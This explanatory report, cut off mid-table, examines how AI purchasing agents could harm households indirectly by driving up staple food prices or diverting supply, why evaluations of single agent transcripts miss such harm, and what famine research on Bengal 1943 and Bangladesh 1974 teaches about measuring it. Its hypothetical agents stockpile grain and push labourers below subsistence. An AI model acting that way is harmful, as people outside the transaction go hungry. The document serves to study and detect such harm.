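# Detecting mass harms that AI agents cause indirectly through markets and supply chains

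## How an AI agent can harm people it never deals with

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as purchases, price changes or approvals, with little human input at each step. Companies have begun to let such agents negotiate with suppliers, place orders and manage stock, and the agents' decisions can harm people who never deal with them. Suppose eight grain traders in one region each run a purchasing agent. Every agent uses the same weather reports to predict that the price of rice will rise, and buys two months' supply early. The orders push the price from 60 to 84 a kilogram. A farm labourer's daily wage of 300, which used to buy 5 kilograms of rice, now buys about 3.6. If the labourer's household needs 4 kilograms a day, it goes short while the rice bought early sits in the traders' warehouses.

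The figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet observed AI agents driving the whole chain of events. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, described the structural risks of agents, which arise when many agents replace human operators, as "mostly theoretical". Parts of the chain are familiar, though. The economist Amartya Sen found that large numbers of people can starve while the total food supply barely falls. Buying early is also ordinary business sense. The consultancy BCG (2026) singles out the food company that reads the signs of a supply shock earliest and hedges against it most precisely.

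This kind of harm is market-mediated, meaning it reaches people through changes in prices, trade or access rather than through an act directed at them. It matters most for essential goods that people cannot go without for long, such as staple food, medicine, heating and shelter. A rise in the price of rice, for example, can put a household's health at risk.

Most current agents consist of a language model plus tools, which are functions that let the model read or change something outside itself. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that compares prices, selects items and completes the checkout for its user. An agent's tools limit what it can do to a market. Stein points out that an agent that can only analyse data may mislead its user, but it cannot act on its own mistake. With a payment tool, the same model can act on that mistake by buying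 something.

### Prices, trade and access

The labourers in the example are harmed by higher prices. Agents can raise the price of an essential good by buying it, as the traders' agents did, or by charging more for it when they act for sellers. Either way, everyone who shops in that market faces higher prices, including people whose own shopkeeper has never used an AI system.

Agents can also harm people through trade, which is less visible because an agent can change where goods go without changing any prices. Agents that control stocks, shipping or the choice of supplier make these decisions daily. For example, a medical distributor's agent might find that deliveries to small rural clinics lose money and cut them from weekly to monthly. Patients could then find that their clinic has run out of insulin, even though its list price hasn't changed. The choice of supplier can also take away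 people's income. If the agents of several flour mills all shift their orders to large farms with tidy electronic records, smallholders lose the sales that paid for their food.

Access covers decisions about eligibility, approval and refusal, such as who gets credit for heating fuel, a tenancy or a place on a benefit programme. The agent may well deal with the applicant, so this route is closer to direct harm than the other two, but the agent's decisions also affect people it never deals with. A refusal affects the applicant's children too, and where places are scarce, one person's approval leaves fewer for people who applied late or had no agent to apply for them. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, notes that open standards now exist for how agents reach tools, make payments and prove their identity, but none determines who gets a resource when many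 agents request it.

Harm through one route can worsen harm through another. When an agent stockpiles goods, fewer are left for sale and the price rises. Households that pay the higher price have less in savings, which a lender's agent checks before it approves a loan. A test of only one route can therefore show a small effect even when the combined effect on a household is large.

### Why a test of single actions misses the harm

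An evaluation gives an AI system set tasks and scores what it does. For an agent, the evaluator usually builds a contained environment, gives the agent a goal and some tools, and keeps a transcript of its messages, its tool calls and their results. A human or machine grader then checks the transcript for forbidden or harmful actions. This works well for an agent that steals a password or deletes a database, because the harmful action appears in the transcript.

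If one of the grain agents is put through such a test, the transcript will contain a forecast, a request for quotes and an order at the market price. The purchase is lawful, the trader wanted it, and human traders place similar orders every week. The labourer does not appear in the transcript. The agent received no message from the household and had no tool that reports what people eat, so even a grader who reads every line carefully will find nothing to object to.

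If each early order adds 3 to the price of a kilogram, one agent acting alone moves the price from 60 to 63, and the labourer's daily wage still buys almost 4.8 kilograms, well above what the household needs. An evaluator who tests the eight agents one at a time will find each one harmless, because the household falls short only when their orders are combined.

Facts outside the transcript can even determine whether a trade helps or harms people. A trader who buys food before a bad harvest and sells it during the shortage makes more food available when it is scarce, which may save lives. If the trader buys on a false alarm or holds the food too long, the same order takes food away from people for no purpose. The grader would need to know how the harvest turned out, when the trader sold, and who could still afford to buy food in between.

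Economists call costs that fall on outsiders externalities, and some writers have applied the idea to agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an "externality of action", in which an agent's order affects people who had no part in the delegation that authorised it. It estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act and the propagation (how far an error runs before anyone looks), then summing over everyone the action reaches. Including outsiders in the sum is right for market-mediated harm, but multiplying by the probability of failure is more doubtful, because the grain agents may harm the labourers while forecasting correctly and serving their owners faithfully. Making agents more obedient to the people who deploy them would therefore not help the labourers.

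Pressure from customers will not reliably punish the agents either. Markets discipline a bad trader when customers can take their business elsewhere. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for agents, observes that this option is not open to people who never chose to deal with the trader, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle. The labourer is in the same position because they are not a customer.

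Human traders also rush to buy, and have done so for as long as there have been grain markets. The case for testing AI agents in particular rests on their speed, their number and above all their similarity. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, set out when the mistakes of AI shoppers would leave market prices undistorted: each consumer must be too small to move the price, and the mistakes must average zero and be independent of one another. Their argument concerns agents that misread what their owners want, but the arithmetic applies to forecasts of the rice price too. If *N* agents each make an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average error is

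σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*].

If each agent's error has standard deviation σ and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average error of a hundred agents has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 0.55σ, and adding more agents barely lowers it. Agents that run on the same underlying model, or that learned from similar data, may well have correlated errors. Aldridge makes this point against a 1993 result that depends on errors cancelling out, in which simulated traders who bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss, came close to the efficiency of human traders.

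Testing real trading agents one at a time cannot measure how strongly their errors correlate. Hadfield and Koh noted in 2025 that few evaluations existed for systems of many agents.

### What agents do in commerce in late 2026

The strongest examples of deployment come from purchasing departments. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate binding contracts with suppliers in volumes no human team could handle, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). These agents already influence trade by helping to determine which suppliers a large company buys from and on what terms. Published accounts focus on the deals and leave out what happens further down the supply chain.

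Consumer agents are also in use, but on a very small scale. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. The e-commerce company Shopify said that agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, but *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that nobody had given a dollar figure for these sales.

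Much larger published figures usually measure AI's influence on purchases rather than purchases made by agents. Salesforce attributed $262 billion of online holiday sales, about a fifth of the world total, to the influence of AI and agents. State of AI, an investor-run site, distinguishes this influence, where a model helps someone decide, from purchases that an agent completes, which are still a very small share of transactions. Both could affect prices, since a million people who follow the same recommendation move a market much as a million agents would, but only the completed purchases involve an agent acting with little human input.

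Sellers are still deciding how much access to give AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes how Amazon blocks outside shopping agents. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, according to LaMontagne in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*. Sellers that admit agents struggle to track them. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper whose agent finds a new retailer but who then buys elsewhere. If a retailer cannot tell which of its own sales came through an agent, an outside observer will have even more difficulty determining how agents affected a whole market.

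In staple food, most of the evidence comes from projects still under way. The closest real case to the grain example is First Milling Company, a leading Saudi flour producer, which is installing agents at all four of its plants to manage procurement, supplier relations and inventory. UkrAgroConsult's *Saudi Arabia’s flour mills implement artificial intelligence* reports the rollout, but results are not yet available. In 2026 the International Grains Council and a partner ran a competition for digital tools in the grain trade, which drew more than 50 entries from start-ups and established firms, according to Feed Planet Magazine. Agents that execute agricultural trades in near real time are at an even earlier stage. AgNavigator's *AI and operational agility set to reshape agriculture trading, McKinsey analysis shows* (2026) presents them as a McKinsey recommendation to trading houses.

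Financial traders sound more sceptical. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported on traders who cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, scheduled a forum for October 28 on how autonomous trading agents might operate and what oversight might apply (EconoTimes, *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum*, 2026).

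Stein's data suggest that agents are increasingly being used to take actions. The study tracked 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. Programs called servers offer these tools, and the number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Software development accounted for 90% of server downloads, business management, finance and customer service together for 5%, and a residual group that included logistics and healthcare for about 1%. Downloads are an imperfect guide to use, because a downloaded tool may sit unused and the count leaves out private systems, where a large company would keep its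 purchasing agent. The low figure for logistics is therefore weak evidence that agents are absent from supply chains.

### What economists expect to gain from agents

Agents attract investment because using a market takes time and effort. Someone has to find sellers, compare offers, negotiate, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents could do all of this at very low cost. An agent can request many quotes at once and keep bargaining long after a person would have given up. It could also help people avoid mistakes that some firms profit from, such as choosing a phone contract that does not fit their usage. Better-informed buying would show producers more clearly what people want.

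These gains could reach poor households too. A buyer who finds a cheaper supplier of rice can feed more people on the same wage, and a miller who wastes less stock can sell for less. A fair test has to count these gains as well as the losses, or it will rate agents as harmful even when they leave most people better fed.

Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question, and warn that agents can be worth adopting for each user and still produce a poor result for everyone. In their example, AI lets people tailor job applications with almost no effort, and employers may then receive so many that they struggle to pick the right candidate. The ease that makes the agent useful also causes the crowding, and the same could happen in a queue for subsidised housing.

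### The order of the work

To detect harm that AI agents cause through markets, a tester first chooses what to measure, such as prices, empty shelves or hungry households. The tester then places agents in small markets and records what they do, as researchers have done by letting language models set prices against one another. These tests don't show who goes without, so the tester also simulates how trade affects households with and without the agents. Because the simulation's assumptions may be wrong, the tester then monitors real markets and real people for the effects it predicts. If harm appears, investigators have to trace responsibility among the many firms and agents that contributed. Someone then has to decide whether to deploy, restrict or withdraw the agents, and whether the harm meets a legal threshold, such as the definitions of catastrophic harm in some AI laws.

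## What famine research found about food supply and access to food

Famine was long explained as a regional shortage of food caused by drought, flood or war. Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, instead examined which people had starved and how they had obtained food before. Sen concluded that huge numbers of people died in Bengal in 1943 and in Bangladesh in 1974 even though there was more food per head than in a recent year without famine. Other researchers have disputed the Bengal figures for decades, and their arguments show what evidence an investigator needs to determine whether a market caused hunger.

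### From what people own to what they can eat

In Sen's framework, a person's endowment is what they start with, such as land, labour, tools or citizenship. People turn endowments into food in several ways. A farmer grows rice, a weaver sells cloth and buys rice, and an unemployed worker in a welfare state claims a benefit. These conversions depend on crop yields, prices, wages and benefit rules, and Sen's term for these factors together is the exchange entitlement mapping. The endowment and the mapping determine the person's entitlement, which is every combination of goods they could legally obtain.

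Entitlement in this sense is a description, not a moral claim. In 1943 people in Bengal died in front of well-stocked food shops because they had nothing to exchange for the food and the state protected the shopkeepers' ownership of it.

For someone who can only trade, at fixed prices *p*, the entitlement that follows from an endowment *x* is

*E*(*x*) = {*y* : *p·y* ≤ *p·x*}.

The person can have any bundle of goods *y* that costs no more than the endowment would sell for. If none of these bundles reaches the subsistence floor (the amount of food below which life or health is at risk), the person will go hungry unless somebody gives them food.

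Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, identifies four sources of such a failure. A fisherman who lives on rice may lose his boat (endowment loss), catch too few fish (production failure), see the price of fish fall relative to rice (exchange failure), or stop receiving a ration he relied on (transfer failure). Bengal had such endowment losses in 1942, when the authorities removed boats that could carry more than ten passengers from much of the delta so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them. AI agents that trade would most directly cause exchange failures, and agents that decide who receives a benefit could cause transfer failures.

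For a person who lives by selling one thing, Sen reduces the framework to a formula:

*F* = *q* × (*p* / *pf*).

Here *q* is the amount the person sells, *p* is its price, *pf* is the price of food, and *F* is the most food the person could buy by spending everything on it. The ratio *p* / *pf* is the food exchange rate, for example kilograms of rice per day of labour. The formula suits a poor rural economy in which many people have only their labour to sell. Sen warned that it would be grossly misleading in some other settings, such as an industrial economy, where people also hold assets and firms buy materials from one another.

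### A day's wage in Bengal, 1941 to 1943

Bengal was a province of British India that covered what is now Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. Japan occupied Burma in early 1942 and cut off Bengal's imports of Burmese rice. That October a cyclone struck the coast, and heavy rain and a fungal disease then damaged the main rice crop. The famine came in 1943. The official inquiry estimated that about 1.5 million people died, while Sen used the inquiry's method and estimated around three million.

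The log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum, a district in the west of the province, recorded the daily wage of an unskilled male labourer. Sen compared these wages with local rice prices. Rice was sold by the seer (about two pounds).

| | December 1941 | November 1942 | May 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily wage (rupees) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Price of a seer of rice (rupees) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
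| Seers that a day's wage bought | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Food exchange rate (December 1941 = 100) | 100 | 38 | 24 |

By May 1943 the wage was about a third higher than in December 1941, but rice cost more than five times as much. A labourer who found 25 days' work in a month (*q*) could obtain about 66 seers (*F*) at the December 1941 rates and 16 at the May 1943 rates. The Governor of Bengal allowed a pound of grain a day for each adult when estimating the province's needs, so the May 1943 wages would have fed only one adult. If the labourer found only 15 days' work, *F* would drop below 10 seers. Sen suspected that employment did fall after the storm damaged the crop, but had little direct evidence.

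Sen estimated Bengal's food supply for 1943 by adding together the winter crop harvested around December 1942, the spring and autumn crops of 1943, and net imports. The total was about 5% below the average of the previous five years but 13% above the total for 1941, when Bengal had no famine. Sen then made several corrections and, where values were doubtful, chose ones that favoured the theory he was disputing, that a food shortage caused the famine. With wheat included and an allowance for population growth, supply per head in 1943 was still about 9% higher than in 1941. Leaving out the extra grain that arrived late in 1943, too late for many of the starving, reduced the difference to about 7%.

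Sen attributed the price increases of 1942 mainly to demand. The government was paying for military construction and other war costs largely by printing money, and people with jobs in the war economy could spend more on food. Employers and the government also guaranteed food to more than a million workers in and around Calcutta, and to their dependants. Agricultural labourers had no such protection, and their wages did not keep up with prices. In the spring of 1943 a mediocre winter crop, speculation and panic buying pushed the price up further. The government added to the increase in March, when it abandoned its attempts to buy rice at controlled prices and went back to buying in the districts at market prices.

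Provincial governments had meanwhile banned rice exports, so traders could not bring cheaper grain into Bengal from neighbouring provinces. In late 1942, winter rice cost about 14 rupees a maund (82 pounds) in Bengal, 8 in Bihar and 6 in Orissa.

Surveys of the victims fit this account of who lost access. In a large sample of villages, 9.6% of fishing families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944. The figure was 6.0% for transport workers (from a small sample), 4.6% for agricultural labourers, 3.8% for craft workers, and 1.3% for peasant farmers and share-croppers. Agricultural labourers were by far the largest group among the destitute. In five villages of Faridpur, a district in the east, 52% of labouring families became destitute, compared with 18% of peasants and share-croppers.

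Share-croppers are the most useful comparison because in a normal year many of them were as poor as the labourers. They were paid with part of the harvest, which they could eat whatever the market price of rice, while labourers paid in money had to buy their food. Barbers also had to exchange their work for food, and by the summer of 1943 a haircut in Birbhum bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941. As hungry villagers gave up haircuts, fish and milk, the people who sold these things lost customers as well as purchasing power.

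### The dispute over the harvest

Critics have attacked both Sen's figures and the advice that might follow from them. The economist Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that a fall in the food supply was the main cause of the Bengal famine. In Osmani's account, Bowbrick distinguished shortages in which sharing out the food could prevent starvation from shortages so deep that people would starve even if the food were shared perfectly. On this view, Sen's theory would make famines worse, because a government that mistakes a deep shortage for a problem of distribution will try to redistribute food that does not exist and will fail to import any.

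The historian Mark Tauger disputed the crop data Sen used. Those data were official estimates based largely on forecasts, and Tauger argued that they missed much of the damage from the fungus and that yields recorded at rice research stations pointed to a far worse harvest. The timing makes his argument plausible, since Ó Gráda (2010) notes in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* that people did not grasp the extent of the fungal damage until they had brought the crop in. One plant pathologist later called the outbreak the most devastating in the records of the discipline.

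Other evidence also points to a real shortage. In February 1943 Bengal's agriculture minister put the year's rice production at 6.9 million tons, against a requirement of 9.3 million. Sen's total for 1943 is about 9.2 million tons. Imports made up only about 0.6 million of that, so most of the gap between his figure and the minister's comes from different estimates of the harvest. Official forecasts for the winter crop, though flawed, showed falls of more than half in several districts, mostly in the west and north. Land sales rose steeply, and even middling peasants had to sell, which would be odd if they had plenty of rice. Bengal also had little to spare in a normal year, when its crop supplied less than 2,000 calories a day per adult man or the equivalent. Ó Gráda concludes that there was a shortage, that nobody can establish its size with any accuracy, and that Bengal might have coped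 with it in peacetime.

However, the harvest fell most in the west of the province, while nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths occurred in the east. Ó Gráda tested several possible explanations across 24 districts and found that the fall in output explained almost none of the variation in deaths. Districts with denser populations and higher death rates before the famine fared worse. Many eastern districts normally bought rice from elsewhere, but in 1943 it did not reach them. The black-market price of rice reached 80 rupees a maund in parts of the east, twice the price in Calcutta. Sen's claim that Bengal had no remarkable overall shortage is unreliable, but there is stronger evidence that hunger followed access to food more closely than local harvests.

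Osmani defends Sen by treating food availability as one parameter inside the entitlement framework rather than a rival to it, so the defence holds whatever the size of the harvest. A crop failure reduces the amount *q* that a farmer can eat or sell, raises the food price *pf* for everyone who buys food, and leaves labourers with fewer days of work. A tester who follows these effects group by group can find famines that began with a bad harvest as well as those that began with inflation. Watching only the total food supply is not a reliable way to find either kind, because the total does not show why fishermen starved while share-croppers mostly survived.

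Osmani accepts that this defence makes entitlement failure close to a definition of famine. Evidence from Bengal therefore cannot refute it in the way it could refute a causal claim. Investigators can use the framework to decide where to look, but they still need separate evidence for a statement such as "war spending raised the price and the harvest did not". Osmani himself found a reconstruction of the Bengal food supply by one critic, Omkar Goswami, close to convincing.

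Bowbrick's fear about remedies seems misplaced. People who have lost access to food need food or the means to buy it, whatever caused the loss, and importing grain may be far easier than restoring the old distribution of income. Sen wrote that breaking any famine calls for a large public stock of food, and he criticised the government for failing to import more.

### Politics, war and disease

Other critics accept that access matters but think that a market account leaves out earlier causes. Stephen Devereux first argued that in the Ethiopian famine of 1972–74, a shortage of food ruined the richer victims and a loss of entitlement ruined the poorer ones. Osmani answers that both groups lost entitlement and only the source of the loss differed. Devereux raised a more serious objection in a 2001 review of the debate, which is that famines are political crises as much as economic ones. A framework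 based on legal ownership explains little of what happens when armies seize grain, burn crops and block roads, or when governments decide whom to feed.

Sen had conceded part of the point in 1981, acknowledging that looting falls outside the framework and citing a Chinese famine of 1925 in which retreating troops carried off a district's grain and the troops who replaced them took the rest. In *Famines and Economics*, Ravallion (1996) addressed the broader objection that legal entitlements explain nothing where law and order has collapsed. Ravallion found that informal help between neighbours and relatives often breaks down in a famine, but property law usually holds, and most victims starve without anyone breaking it. Ravallion names Somalia in the early 1990s as a clear exception.

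Ravallion's finding addresses the concern about theft better than the concern about policy. The removal of boats in Bengal and the bans on trade between provinces were both lawful. The framework can represent the first as a lost endowment and the second as a higher food price, but it does not explain why officials chose them, so an investigator who looks only at the price of rice will miss the decision that raised it.

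Alex de Waal raised a different problem after fieldwork in Darfur, in western Sudan, where deaths bore little relation to how much food entitlement each group had lost. Many people died of infections after migrating to places with crowded camps and dirty water. De Waal also found that families chose to go hungry rather than sell their animals and seed for food.

Osmani accepts the point about disease as a limit of the framework, because Sen designed it to explain how a famine starts, not who dies once it is under way. In Bengal, for example, starvation was worst in the late summer and autumn of 1943, but deaths peaked in December, when cholera, malaria and smallpox were spreading. Ravallion adds that hunger and disease are not independent causes, because people moved to the camps in search of food. Osmani treats the choice of families who kept their animals as an entitlement failure spread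 over time, because they could eat enough in one year or the next, but not in both.

De Waal's two findings complicate measurement. A household that still owns a cow may already be going hungry to keep it, and death counts reflect the state of the water supply as well as grain prices.

### The search for hidden rice

During the Bengal famine, the authorities in London, Delhi and Calcutta maintained that the province had enough rice and that merchants, farmers and frightened consumers were hoarding it. Ó Gráda traces this belief through newspapers and official papers. H. S. Suhrawardy, the provincial minister in charge of civilian food supplies from the spring of 1943, insisted at first that there was a "sufficiency", and later said that talk of shortage would only have increased panic and hoarding.

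On 7 June 1943 the government began searching for the rice across the whole province outside Calcutta and the neighbouring city of Howrah, with the help of thirty thousand temporary workers. By early July it had found about 100,000 tons in stocks of 400 maunds (roughly 15 tonnes) or more. Bengal needed 9.3 million tons a year, so this would have fed it for about four days. The Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, nevertheless took the result as a sign of how much food was available.

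In August, 2,850 officers searched Calcutta and Howrah for two days and visited 250,000 homes and businesses. According to a confidential government memorandum in September, the search of the districts had found a little over 300,000 tons, about twelve days' supply, and people needed almost all of it for their own use. It also reported that officers had found practically no hoards in Calcutta.

Two further pieces of evidence count against large hoards. The authorities prosecuted traders throughout the famine, but seldom over rice. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July 1943, only 43 concerned rice, compared with 115 for sugar. Speculators with large stocks would also have sold them when a good new crop arrived at the end of 1943, but the price of rice fell by less than such sales would have caused. Ó Gráda does not claim that nobody speculated, and this evidence does not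 prove it. Prosecutors may have missed well-connected rice merchants, and small stocks in many homes can add up. But the theory requires a very large amount of hidden rice, which a determined search failed to find.

The belief that hoarding had caused the shortage did harm because it gave ministers a reason not to send food and made their refusal easier to defend. By mid-July Linlithgow had changed his mind and was asking London for imports as a matter of extreme urgency. On 31 July the war cabinet held that hoarding, not a physical deficiency, had caused the shortage, and that imports would not solve the problem. It offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would go to Colombo to await instructions. In September it decided again that it could not divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. The hoarding theory was not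 the only reason for the delay. Ships were scarce, and Ó Gráda puts the main blame on the priority the cabinet gave to the war.

Sen had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same officials, who in his account estimated the food supply about right but failed because they thought a famine required a large shortage. In Ó Gráda's account, they knew of a shortage and explained it away by blaming the market. The records contain both kinds of reasoning, sometimes from the same office. They leave little doubt that a market explanation can be as wrong, and as deadly, as one based only on the harvest. An investigator who suspects AI purchasing agents of stockpiling should therefore find and count the stock, since a high price is equally consistent with hoarding and a bad harvest.

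### Bangladesh in 1974

Better data exist for the famine that struck Bangladesh in the autumn of 1974, after severe floods between June and September. Sen found that more food was available per head that year than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. The three districts that the Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies classed as famine districts had each harvested 10% to 22% more rice than in the previous year. They also had the three steepest falls in the amount of rice that a day's wage could buy. Between June and October, that amount fell by 58% in Rangpur and Sylhet and by 70% in Mymensingh. Across all 19 districts, the size of the fall was only weakly correlated with the severity of the famine, with a rank correlation of 0.32. The floods had also stopped work in the fields at what is normally the busiest time of the year.

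The supply figure for 1974 depends on which harvest is counted. Sen counted the winter crop harvested around December 1973, which people ate during 1974. If the flood-damaged crop of December 1974 is counted instead, 1974 becomes a poor year rather than a good one. That crop was still in the fields during the famine, so nobody could have eaten it, but traders could anticipate its loss and hold back the rice they already had.

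Ravallion tested whether traders held back too much rice by checking whether the errors in their price forecasts were predictable. A rise in price after a flood does not settle the question, because storing rice before a real shortage can save lives. Traders who make good use of public news will sometimes guess the future price too high and sometimes too low, but nobody should be able to predict their errors from news they already had. This means the covariance of *e* and *n* should be zero, where *e* is the forecast price minus the price that later prevailed and *n* is the news at the time of the forecast.

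In Bangladesh in 1974, newspaper reports of flood damage pushed up the price of rice by more than later prices justified, and forecasting errors were larger when the reported damage was greater. The price more than doubled between March and October, then fell almost as sharply in the week or two before the new harvest began to arrive in November. That harvest was less than 5% smaller than the previous one, which had been unusually large. Ravallion concludes that traders hoarded more than they would have in a competitive market with well-informed expectations, and that Bangladesh had enough rice to avoid the famine if people had spread its use better over time.

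This is the best evidence that speculation turned a modest shock into mass starvation, but it is indirect. No reliable figures exist for the stocks that traders held, and nobody surveyed their expectations during the famine, so Ravallion had to infer excessive hoarding from how prices behaved. A survey of Bangladeshi rice traders supports this inference: every trader in the sample tended to overestimate price changes. Errors like these do not cancel out because they all run in the same direction, as they do among AI agents that share a model.

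The traders had some reason to be alarmed. Bangladesh depended on imported grain, and the United States threatened to cut off food aid because the country was selling jute to Cuba. In September and October, at the height of the famine, grain imports were less than a fifth of what they had been in the same months of 1973. Ravallion thinks that stockholders expected the government to fail to bring prices down, and that the threat to food aid encouraged this belief. If the government had held large grain stocks, the same floods and the same traders might not have led to a famine.

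Quddus and Becker (1994) reached a related result. According to Ravallion's summary, they showed that the way rice prices formed in Bangladesh was consistent with a speculative bubble even if traders' expectations were rational. In a bubble, a trader pays more than the likely harvest justifies because they expect to sell at a still higher price. Each trader may be acting sensibly, so a test for foolish forecasts could miss the problem. However, the result doesn't establish that a bubble occurred, and the two studies differ on whether traders were making avoidable mistakes.

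Access to rice also depended on wages. Wages in Bangladesh normally adjusted to prices in a fairly regular way, but this pattern broke down during the famine. Ravallion estimates that if it had held, a day's wage would have bought almost twice as much rice in the worst months. A test of the grain market alone would have missed this loss of purchasing power, which fell on the people most likely to die.

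### How often famine occurs without a collapse in supply

Ravallion's review finds that famines have "quite often" happened without a fall in the current food supply. The studies it cites cover Europe between 1500 and 1800, India in the nineteenth century, Bengal in 1943, Bangladesh in 1974 and Sudan in the mid-1980s. The crop data leave the Bengal case in dispute, and the food supply figures for many older famines are no more reliable. The evidence supports reading "often" as "repeatedly" but not as "usually", because there is no complete list of famines with trustworthy supply figures from which to calculate a share.

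The evidence that famines can happen without a food shortage looks weaker when famines are weighed by deaths. The Chinese famine of 1959–61 killed between 15 and 30 million people, more than any other of the twentieth century, and food output fell dramatically. Output also fell sharply before the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, which killed several million. Food was short in both cases, though the total supply does not explain who went without.

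Some wartime famines fit neither description well. In the winter of 1944–45, the food shortage in the German-occupied Netherlands affected almost the whole population, so differences between people's jobs explain less there than in Bengal. In Somalia, legal ownership broke down. Fighting can also keep food from reaching people who can pay for it, in which case a measure based on wages and prices will understate the harm.

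The clearest evidence that food supply is a poor predictor of famine comes from Africa in 1983–84. Food output was 11% below its level of a few years earlier in Ethiopia and 13% below in Sudan, and both countries had severe famines. In Cape Verde and Zimbabwe, output fell by around 40% in the same period, but neither had a famine and death rates went down.

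## Choosing what to measure and when a price change counts as harm

In a hypothetical district, 100,000 people eat 60 tonnes of grain a day, or 600 g each. Of these people, 40,000 are labourers who spend 30 rupees a day on grain and cannot spend more. AI purchasing agents working for several traders then start putting nine tonnes a day into storage, and the price rises by 60%, from 50 to 80 rupees a kilogram. A labourer's 30 rupees now buys 375 g, which is below the subsistence floor of 400 g. The other 60,000 people grow their own grain or can afford the new price, and they eat as much as before. The harvest has not changed, and the nine tonnes stored each day equal the total cut in the labourers' consumption, which is 225 g each.

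The headcount below the floor has gone from 0 to 40,000, but a tester who tracks something else may see little wrong.

| Measure | Before | After | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total supply per day | 60 tonnes | 60 tonnes | Who can obtain the grain |
| Average consumption | 600 g | 510 g | The gap between labourers and everyone else |
| Average price per kg | 50 rupees | 80 rupees | Wages, and how near buyers already were to the floor |
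| Consumer surplus lost per labourer per day | – | 14 rupees | Needs that people cannot back with money |
| Headcount below the floor | 0 | 40,000 | How far below, and for how long |
| Person-days below the floor in a month | 0 | 1.2 million | Whether many people go short briefly or a few for a long time |
| Deaths | Normal | Unknown for months | Hunger that people survive |

The price gives the earliest warning, but a tester cannot work out the harm from the price alone. A 50% rise would have left every labourer at exactly 400 g, so the whole headcount comes from the last five rupees of the increase. If wages had also risen by 60%, no labourer would have lost anything.

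Economists usually measure what buyers lose from a price rise by the fall in consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most people would have paid for a good and what they do pay. If the price of a food rises from 50 to 80 rupees a kilogram, a labourer who always spends 30 rupees a day on it loses 30 × ln(80/50), or about 14 rupees a day. A clerk who keeps buying 600 g a day pays 18 rupees more and so loses 18. The clerk's measured loss is greater, although only the labourer goes hungry, because consumer surplus depends on what people are able to pay and the labourer has only 30 rupees.

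The headcount includes the right people but doesn't measure how far below the floor they are. It would still be 40,000 if they were eating 200 g. A tester can add the total shortfall, which is 25 g for each labourer, or one tonne a day. That is a ninth of what the traders are storing, so releasing a small amount of grain to the labourers would bring them all up to the floor. Person-days account for duration, but 40,000 people going short for three days and 1,000 going short for 120 days both come to 120,000 person-days, even though the longer spell is far more likely to kill. The tester should therefore also report the length of the longest spells.

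Deaths are the most important harm to measure, but they are the last to appear. They are also hard to count. The estimates Ravallion cites for the Soviet famine of 1932–33 range from 1 million to 11 million deaths. One of the few reliable series comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh where researchers studying diarrhoeal disease happened to be recording deaths in 1974. Deaths there began to rise around June of that year and took two years to return to their earlier level. A tester who waited for such a series would learn of the harm too late to prevent it.

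### Why deaths depend on how people share the grain

Famine deaths depend on the distribution of food as well as its amount. Ravallion derives this by assuming that a person's health depends on how much they eat and on their constitution, that people die if their health falls below some minimum, and that most people's constitutions are near the middle of the range, with fewer at the extremes. Above a critical intake, each extra gram of food then adds less to the chance of survival than the gram before it. Moving a gram from someone who eats little to someone who eats a lot therefore lowers the first person's chance of survival more than it raises the second person's.

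Suppose the risk of dying over a season is 0.8% for people who eat 700 g of grain a day, 1% at 600 g, 1.5% at 500 g, 4% at 400 g and 10% at 300 g. These rates are invented, but the risk rises more with each 100 g cut, as the argument requires. A village of 1,000 people has 500 kg of grain a day.

| How the village shares 500 kg a day | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Everyone eats 500 g | 15 |
| Half eat 600 g, half eat 400 g | 25 |
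| Half eat 700 g, half eat 300 g | 54 |

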